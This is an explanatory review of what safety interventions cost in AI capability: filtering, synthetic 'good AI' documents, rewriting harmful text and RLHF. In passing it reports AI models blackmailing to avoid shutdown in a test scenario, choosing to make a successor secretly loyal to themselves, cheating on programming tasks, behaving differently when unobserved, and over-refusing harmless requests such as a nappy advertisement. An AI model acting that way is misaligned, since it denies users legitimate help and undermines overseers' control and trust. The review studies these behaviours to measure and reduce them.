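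Such ratios make the effect look larger than it might feel to a user, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Loss also makes token filtering look more effective, because the method deliberately gives models less practice at predicting medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on questions as well. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the baseline's. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering. Scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall.

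The final classifier for this method has 224 million parameters and has to run on every token of the training text. By the usual rules of thumb, this would add several per cent to the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but well under 1% for a 100-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is a bigger concern than compute. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate with a stricter threshold, which catches more of the medical text, but the stricter filters also raised the loss on everything else.

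Gradient masking handles labelling errors differently. It keeps the harmful text but controls where the model stores what it learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests a version called selective gradient masking on a model with 254 million parameters, again using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method reserves a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved part. For some of the text that is clearly about other subjects, the developer switches the reserved part off during training, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes most of the model's biology knowledge.

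This works even when labels are missing, because once the reserved part has specialised, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. In a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from fewer than a million tokens, whereas with a plain filter it would have learned from all 144 million.

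The table gives the capability losses in the biology experiment as equivalent amounts of compute. Higher figures are better in the first column and worse in the other two.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and neighbouring subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

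Gradient masking removes the most biology knowledge and harms neighbouring subjects far less than the strict filter does. It is the only one of the three methods that reduces general knowledge, because it uses compute to train on text and later deletes what the model learned from it. Its 5% compute penalty is about six times the compute that the full *Deep Ignorance* filter required, so gradient masking makes sense mainly where reliable labels are hard to get.

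The method could also produce both a full model for vetted users and a safe model for everyone else from one training run. This failed with the standard settings because the model already had a capability cost of 85% in biology before the deletion. A looser variant did better, with a cost of 30% before the deletion and 88% after. The paper describes these findings as early, and they come from a model far smaller than any commercial one.

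### When later training needs examples of harm

The results so far concern knowledge that the developer wants the model to lack altogether, but a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid using it or to moderate a forum. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of either of two large text collections made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it.

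In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what this means for post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice.

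As the 4chan share rose, the base models wrote more toxic text but also got better at recognising it. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of the 25% model distinguished toxic from harmless text about one percentage point more accurately on average, and more of that model's components specialised in the distinction.

The researchers then corrected the models with inference-time intervention, which finds the directions in a model's activations that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the activations towards the harmless side as the model generates text. After this correction, models trained on data with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone, but toxicity rose again beyond a certain share.

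A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why. When a very small network was trained on few examples of a pattern, it stored that pattern in a direction that overlapped with those of unrelated patterns. With more examples, the overlap shrank. If toxicity works the same way in a real model, steering a model trained on little toxic text will disturb other abilities as well, so filtering the pretraining data will increase the capability loss from post-training. This resembles the part of Young's tax rate that comes from unrelated features sharing space.

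This result has limitations. Li and colleagues held the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more. That might explain why a moderate amount of 4chan text improved MMLU scores. 4chan also differs from ordinary web pages in ways besides toxicity, such as its conversational style. And developers don't usually make chatbots polite by steering their activations. Still, the finding fits with the earlier work on identifying toxicity, and together they make it doubtful that removing all toxic text would reduce the total capability lost in making a model polite.

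Filtering out knowledge could create the same problem, because a model without medical knowledge might fail to recognize a medical question it should decline. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

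Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words add up to an insult. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which the filter had removed together. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole filtered subject, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and discuss another.

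### What changes with much more compute

Filtering may also have a drawback that would appear only in very large training runs. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied quality filters, which developers use to select good writing from the web. These filters discard far more text than safety filters do. The five in the study kept between 2% and 50% of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

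The unfiltered sample gave the worst models when compute was scarce and the best when there was enough of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually overtook all the others, even though they were tested on predicting relatively clean text. The filtered sets were so small that they had to be repeated many times during training, and new text of poor quality helped more than another repetition of good text. Larger models even learned something useful from web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

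Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples. Extrapolating from the results, they estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token collection could beat training on a standard filtered version once the training compute reaches about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 30 million times the compute used for each *Deep Ignorance* model, so the forecast extends very far beyond the evidence.

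This is not a case against safety filters, which are meant to make the model worse at something. A quality filter is meant to make the model better, so it has failed if the unfiltered model performs better. The two also affect behaviour differently. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that quality filters made models produce more toxic text. But if the forecast holds, it has some consequences for safety filters too.

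Filtered text is harder to replace when a developer is already training on everything available. Anthropic drew replacements from a larger pool, but this developer would have to repeat text or train on less. That would hardly matter if the filter removed 1% of documents, but if it removed 8%, including much of the available writing on virology and immunology, the loss of capability in those subjects could be noticeable.

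The filter would also have to process more text, because quality filters would no longer have removed most of the web beforehand. But at the *Deep Ignorance* rate, scanning 240 trillion tokens would take only about 3 × 10²² operations, which is roughly what it took to train one of that paper's models and a negligible fraction of 10³⁰.

The more serious difficulty is that a model able to learn from shuffled web pages may also learn from whatever dangerous text the filter misses. The developer would then need a stricter filter to get the same safety, and it would remove more useful text. So far the evidence suggests the opposite trend, as Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the trend could reverse in models that can learn a subject from a few examples.

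### Facts and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with biology seemed to conflict with the results on toxic text. They suggest that a model learns precise facts about science or engineering from a small set of documents, and can't work those facts out without them. A propensity, such as being rude or willing to go along with a harmful request, requires no particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning attacks.

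*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on image generators. It trained the same model on collections of about eight million pictures that differed in their share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. It then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit something unsafe.

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) |
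|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (original collection) | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |

Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. The last column hardly changes, and two other measures, of how well images match their prompts and how much people would like them, showed no systematic decline either. But removing all 96,000 unsafe images from the original collection lowered unsafe output by only about four points, and the model trained without them still produced unsafe images for one prompt in six.

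To check whether the filter had missed too much, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that four separate safety classifiers all accepted. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they used real photographs instead of the original collection's machine-made images, it was 23.1%. Their best explanation is that the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Filtering had the largest effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model has to have seen in order to draw. Hateful images and self-harm, which depend more on context, showed no clear relationship with the training data. A language model can presumably combine harmless parts at least as freely, although the experiment can't show that directly.

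The benefit was also less durable than the knowledge gaps in the *Deep Ignorance* models. After fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, the fully filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model was still safer than those trained on unsafe images, but by a smaller margin.

Filtering is therefore an efficient way to keep a model from learning a narrow, well-defined body of facts. The filter uses around 1% of training compute or less, and the loss in general ability is too small for the experiments so far to separate from noise. The loss grows when the dangerous facts are closely tied to a subject that many customers need, and when there is no spare text to replace what the filter removes. A filter aimed at a general disposition, such as politeness or refusing to help with crimes, takes just as little compute but is much less effective. The developer would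 still have to pay for post-training, and might have to pay more for it than without the filter if the results on toxic text carry over to ordinary safety training.

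## What it costs to add or rewrite text for safety before post-training

Developers can also try to make a model safer by adding text to the pretraining data, or by rewriting the harmful parts instead of deleting them. Both methods take compute to produce the new text, and changing the data may make the model less capable in other areas. In the published experiments, average benchmark scores fell by five points at most and often didn't fall at all. The safety gains varied much more, from nearly nothing to very large.

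### Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems

The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. One version had ordinary text, and another had most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

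Claude Opus 4.5 read articles, interviews and a textbook on AI safety and wrote a test of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, a model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, several other language models then wrote thousands of news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts, film plots and other documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, and explained why it had rejected one of the options. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the documents' effect extends to new situations.

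The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows results on the questions with matching documents, after SFT and DPO, with the model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
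| Ordinary plus good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and most of the gain survived post-training. After post-training, the model trained on examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This resembles the 4chan experiment, in which some exposure to toxic text made a model easier to correct. But when the bad examples were added only in midtraining or later, the model still behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary text.

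These figures probably overstate the gain in safety. A model that guesses between two options will pick the misaligned one half the time, so 45% may reflect confusion more than misalignment. The documents were also based on the test questions. The effect isn't mere memorisation, since it also appears on the other 1,503 questions, but those have the same format and cover the same concerns. Fiction that was further from the test, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, was much less effective. And OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Allen Institute model trained without any of these documents, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time with the same prompt. It differs from the other models in many ways, but its score suggests that a developer can reach a similar result by other means.

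Training on the documents takes only about 1% more compute. Several models wrote them, some with 32 billion parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, writing a token with a model of that size takes about one and a half times as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on it. Writing the documents and training on them would then take 2% to 3% of pretraining compute, or more if the writing models reason at length before each document. The share would shrink for a larger model if the same number of documents were enough, but nobody has established that.

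### Whether the documents weakened the models

Tice and colleagues tested the finished models on seven benchmarks. The table shows four of them and the average of all seven. ARC Easy has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and PIQA has questions about which of two ways to do an everyday physical task makes sense. "Late" means the documents appeared only in midtraining, and "last" means they appeared only in a short extra stage after it.

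| Training text | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Filtered | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Unfiltered, good examples late | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Unfiltered, good examples last | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
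| Filtered, good examples throughout | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Filtered, good examples late | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Filtered, good examples last | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples late | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples last | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

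The researchers conclude that good examples reduce the average by two to four points, that MMLU and instruction following stay largely the same, and that there is no notable safety tax. Instruction following did hold steady, but MMLU held steady only when the examples were included throughout pretraining. It fell by six points in both versions that added them later to unfiltered text. In the version with examples throughout, ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points, a significant loss for a customer who needs those abilities.

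The other rows make it doubtful that good examples caused these drops. PIQA scores fell almost equally with good and bad examples at every stage, so the good behaviour in the documents can't be the reason, and the drop may be a general effect of mixing this kind of synthetic text into DCLM. The six-point drop in MMLU didn't appear in the models with bad examples, but it didn't appear in the filtered models with the same good examples either. When the good examples ran throughout filtered text, ARC Easy and PIQA scores held up while GSM8K fell by 11 points. If the documents damaged particular abilities, scores should fall on the same tests each time.

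Random variation between runs could explain much of this. Each row is a single run because a full run cost about $35,000. The unfiltered baseline reused a *Deep Ignorance* model, and the models with documents throughout had their data in a different order. Averaging the seven rounded scores gives a loss of 1.9 to 4.6 points from adding good examples to unfiltered text. On filtered text, the change ranges from a loss of about one point to a gain of half a point, compared with the filtered model that had no such examples. The experiment therefore rules out a disastrous loss of general ability but can't distinguish a three-point loss from none.

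Adding the documents late makes them much easier to revise. The extra stage used only one billion tokens, about 0.2% of what the base model had already been trained on. Half were synthetic documents and half were repeated from midtraining. After post-training, and with the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt, this model made misaligned choices 9% of the time. The rate was the same for the model with ten times as many documents spread throughout its training, and 14% for the midtraining version. A developer could therefore get most of the measured benefit by further training an existing base model, and could discard the result if it turned out badly.

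### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting keeps the information in a harmful document but changes how the document presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this on a large scale for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored their web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using a language model together with a smaller classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores. They then treated documents according to their score:

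- Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For documents that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that explained the context and the risks. One web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.
- Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the other speaker declines and says why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

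This produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained models with progressively more of these ingredients and gave them all similar post-training, including safety examples. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request, and differences appeared only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The table gives the attack success rate after that fine-tuning, along with the average score on nine capability benchmarks.

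| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Capability average |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Deleting the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in, whereas the full set of rewritten text nearly halved the attack success rate. The first row is a model with ordinary data and ordinary safety training, so it serves as a direct baseline for doing nothing in pretraining. The capability average hardly changed from that baseline, so on these figures the data-level interventions caused no loss of capability.

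However, the benchmarks could easily have missed a loss, because some scores were already too close to chance to fall noticeably. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on a five-option commonsense test, where guessing gives 20%. The GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, a third of a very low score, and the score on a test of common sense rose by three points.

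The rewriting may also have hidden a capability loss by improving the text in other ways. Language models write cleaner prose than many web pages contain, and small models can learn more from it. A baseline trained on an equal amount of rewritten harmless text would show how large that effect is.

Preparing the text took a lot of compute compared with training such a small model. By the usual rules of thumb, generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. If the 7-billion-parameter scoring model read all 600 billion tokens, scoring took more compute than training. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, the two steps together would take about 3% as much compute as training. Maini and colleagues also published the rewritten text, so other developers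 can use it without paying to reproduce it.

To reach the lowest attack success rate they report, 8.4%, they also inserted a special warning token at random places in harmful text, so that the model learned to associate the two. They then used a decoding method called SafeBeam, which follows several possible continuations of an answer at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the warning token. Their tests used ten continuations, which takes many times the usual computation for every answer. This extra computation recurs for as long as the model is in use, and benchmark scores don't include it.

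### When to introduce the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing with the same rewritten text and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, the model trained only on documents that the filter had classified as safe.

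| Rewritten text enters after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Using the rewritten text from the start of training gave the best average, 1.1 points above the model that never saw it. The developers of that model, shown in the last row, had removed all the text they considered harmful and replaced it with more safe text. The experiment therefore compares rewriting with removal. No model in it trained on the original web text, so the result doesn't show that safety work makes a model more capable than it would be without any.

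TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, accounts for most of the difference. The rewritten documents may have restored facts that filtering had removed. If so, rewriting undoes some of the damage of filtering, but a model trained on the original documents might have known those facts too. In tests by Maini and colleagues, the fully rewritten version scored 0.2 points above the safe-only model and a negligible 0.1 above the one with original text. On TriviaQA, however, it did slightly worse than the safe-only model, which doesn't fit the explanation that rewriting restores lost facts.

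The models that started earlier also saw more synthetic text in total, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. With ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues found that base models were safest when the rewritten text was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. After benign fine-tuning, the models that started at 20% were safest. Starting at the beginning or after 20% also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless everyday requests. A developer could therefore leave the first fifth of pretraining unchanged apart from filtering, with an apparent loss of half a point, which is well within the range that chance could produce.

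### Inserting safety judgements into the text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that safe text isn't enough to make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless facts into harmful advice. They demonstrated this with invented drugs and effects. A model that had learned which drug causes heart failure, as a patient might need to know, could often be tricked into naming a drug that would cause it. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped this but lowered accuracy on general questions from 73% to 54%. The drop might be smaller in practice, because some of these questions were about the removed effects.

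Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains the model to check its own output. A small classifier adds a verdict after each segment of about 100 words in the pretraining text, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. If a segment is unsafe, the text ends after the verdict. The model learns to predict the verdicts along with the words, and post-training uses answers in the same format. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, it should label the passage unsafe and stop.

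The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding the verdicts lowered the average score on six knowledge and commonsense tests from 47.6 to 46.8. The model trained with verdicts followed instructions slightly better and gave helpful answers to 96% of ordinary requests, compared with 94% for the baseline. By the same rules of thumb as before, the classifier's labelling took about 12% as much compute as training the model, and this share would be smaller for a larger model. The finished model also has to write a verdict about every hundred words, which makes each answer slightly slower and more expensive.

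The safety gain depended on changing both stages. One test began the model's answer with a few words of compliance and let it continue. The model then gave harmful answers this often:

| Where the verdicts appeared | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 7.5% |

A developer who added verdicts in pretraining and then used ordinary post-training would have accepted the capability loss from changing the data and gained nothing. Post-training alone could provide most of the improvement. The pretraining step should therefore be judged by weighing the further fall from 17.7% to 7.5% against the labelling work and the 0.8-point loss, if that loss is real. Li and colleagues report similar advantages for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

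The protection also depends on who controls the model. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests when they mixed in 30 of the original post-training examples and prompted it to begin with a verdict. Without those two precautions the rate was 79.5%, and even after fine-tuning on harmless arithmetic it was 20.75%. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can take both precautions, but one that publishes its model's weights can't make users take them.

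Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM and found a loss that did not show up in the earlier capability averages. SafeLM scored 13% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 27% for their own baseline. It gave helpful answers to 89% of ordinary requests, but declined, for example, to write an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that it shouldn't promote products related to children. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on a different set of 300 harmless requests. SafeLM and the newer baseline had different post-training, so the pretraining text may not be the cause.

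### Tests on larger models

The models discussed so far all have fewer than seven billion parameters and little reasoning ability. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test closer to commercial practice. OpenAI trained a base model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. One version was trained on good examples, another on bad ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training that could confound the comparison.

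The three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on competitive programming problems. These tests are harder than the ones above, and the model was capable enough that a loss of ability could have shown. But OpenAI tested the models only after reinforcement learning, which may have repaired any earlier damage.

The safety benefit was much smaller than in the original experiment. On the original multiple-choice questions, documents about well-behaved AI systems still helped and documents about badly behaved ones still hurt, but by less. In a wider set of chat tests, including tests of deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules, both versions with extra documents did as well as the baseline or better. Whether the AI systems in the documents had behaved well or badly made little consistent difference. On tests where the model acted with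 tools, such as programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the baseline and the two versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misconduct may make the subject more noticeable to a model, however the story ends. It also says that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that documents might work better earlier in training. If a developer wants honest behaviour in tool-using tasks and the documents don't improve it, the developer has used compute and staff time and still needs another method, even if the model loses no capability.

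Different documents gave a better result on a model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super base model on synthetic texts about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should think and behave. They trained four versions of the model, which differed in the order of the material and whether it included explicit reasoning, and a control that had only ordinary midtraining text. They tested all five after midtraining, after SFT, and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K.

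In one test, a fictional scenario gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The four constitutional models did so less often than the control, by an average of 18.5 points after midtraining, 18.7 after SFT and 17.5 after the benign fine-tuning. They also gave better answers to unfamiliar questions about AI safety at every stage. On MMLU, ARC Easy, PIQA and GSM8K, their average was no lower than the control's at any stage. This is better evidence that the capability loss is negligible than the small-model experiments, because an average over four models is less affected by chance than a single run and the control had also gone through midtraining. But most of these benchmarks are easy for such a large model, so a loss on harder tasks could have gone unnoticed.

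The benefit was again uneven. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models also did better under pressure from a user, when two values conflicted, and when they might behave differently if they thought nobody was watching, but those advantages disappeared after SFT. The experiment can't show whether midtraining was the best place for the constitutional content, because no model received the same content during SFT instead. The SFT was also small by commercial standards, and no preference training or reinforcement learning followed it.

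Anthropic tested the approach on its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, then gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large collection of this text, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't involve blackmail, and many were no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. More text helped, up to the largest collection tested, about 350 million tokens.

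Anthropic's researchers then checked whether later reinforcement learning would erase the effect. They took several versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained with the documents and some without, and ran reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless. The versions trained with the documents stayed ahead and improved further. This conflicts with OpenAI's result less directly than it seems to, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded safe behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. Only OpenAI's result therefore shows how well the effect survives training with other aims.

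The content of the text might explain the difference between the two companies' results, since both used similar amounts, roughly 300 to 350 million tokens. OpenAI's documents described AI systems making particular choices, whereas Anthropic's also explained the principles behind good choices. Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training, where examples of good behaviour worked much better when the model also gave its reasons. The choice of test matters too. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good examples clearly beat the bad ones, so a developer who tested only for blackmail would have judged the same model much more favourably.

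Anthropic's results also show that a data intervention has to compete with post-training that needs little data. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on just three million tokens of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas cut misconduct across three test scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Anthropic still uses both methods because their benefits add up, and it has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Any loss of capability was evidently small enough for Anthropic to accept, but Kutasov and colleagues publish no capability scores, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

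## What safety fine-tuning and RLHF cost

Safety fine-tuning can take almost no compute. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) spent ten minutes on eight GPUs, or about 1.3 GPU-hours, training a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining the Olmo 3 model of the same size took over a million GPU-hours. Lost capability is the greater drawback. Reasoning accuracy fell by half in the *Safety Tax* experiment, although more careful methods have kept average scores on similar tests almost unchanged. Even those methods can make a model refuse many harmless requests.

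### How a model loses ability

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one set of parameters, so a change that makes it safer can also affect how it solves equations. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is known as forgetting. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trace it to gradients that conflict. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If *g*ₛ is the gradient of the safety loss, *g*ᵣ the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the size of the step, one step of safety training changes the reasoning loss by approximately

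−η⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. When it is negative, the training step raises the reasoning loss. The harm from one step is tiny, but it accumulates, and if the training data contains no reasoning problems, no part of the training counteracts it.

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. DPO widens the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer by making the preferred one more likely or the rejected one less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested a variant of DPO on three narrow tasks and found that at least 96% of the widening came from suppressing rejected answers. Accuracy at extracting information stayed within five points of its earlier level, while performance on a routing task got much worse. According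 to the paper, these results may not carry over to safety training.

Post-training can make a model overconfident too. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance, so the model learns to guess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes giving the model 0.5 for declining to answer, so that answering has the higher expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Before this training, when the model thought for longer about test questions it had declined after brief thinking, it answered 41% of them incorrectly. After the training, this fell to 12%.

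Over-refusal arises because safety examples pair alarming words with refusals, and a model may learn to respond to the words instead of the danger. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that studies of some models suggest post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes underlying knowledge. A model may therefore refuse to give the safe dose of a medicine even though it has retained that information.

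### What the KL penalty does

RLHF limits these losses with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models distribute their probabilities. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero when the models are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets how much additional reward is needed to offset a given increase in KL.

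If training could reach the exact optimum, the probability of each answer *y* would be

*p*_new(*y*) ∝ *p*_start(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*)/β)

DPO derives its loss from this formula, so it has the same β. An invented example shows the effect of changing β. A model initially refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 1 higher than for complying. The model also initially refuses a similar-sounding harmless question 2% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores refusing that question 0.2 higher than answering it helpfully.

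| β | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 53% |

With a tight penalty, at the top, the model hardly changes and remains unsafe. Loosening the penalty to 0.1 fixes the response to the harmful request. Loosening it further doesn't improve that response, but it lets a minor error in the reward cause a refusal more than half the time. The same formula explains why answers become less varied, since a small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer.

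The KL penalty is an imprecise way to prevent forgetting. It applies only to the prompts used in training, so training only on safety prompts doesn't directly limit changes in how the model does mathematics. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the penalty also shrinks the whole update without removing the part that interferes with other skills. In Young's geometric theory, the penalty limits how far the model can move but not in which direction.

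### InstructGPT and the first repairs

OpenAI met the problem in 2022 with InstructGPT. RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public language tests. OpenAI's repair was to mix pretraining text into RLHF, which added a third term to the objective:

reward − β × KL + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

Mixing ordinary text into RLHF meant that each update also trained the model to predict that text, which counteracted the reward when it pushed the model away from a general skill. Canale, reviewing this history, reports that the mixing greatly reduced the losses in capability. Leike's rough guess is that the total cost of the alignment work was modest compared with the cost of developing GPT-3.

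Two Anthropic studies suggested that larger models lose less capability. Askell and colleagues (2021) found that a prompt of example conversations barely reduced large models' scores, although the drop on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, did not depend on model size. Bai and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to models of different sizes. On tests without worked examples in the prompt, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion improved.

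That improvement doesn't show that safety training makes large models more capable, because Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness at the same time, and a model that has learned to follow instructions should do better on a test that gives it only instructions. More recent measurements on small models also don't show the loss shrinking steadily as models grow. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on safety data, scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.

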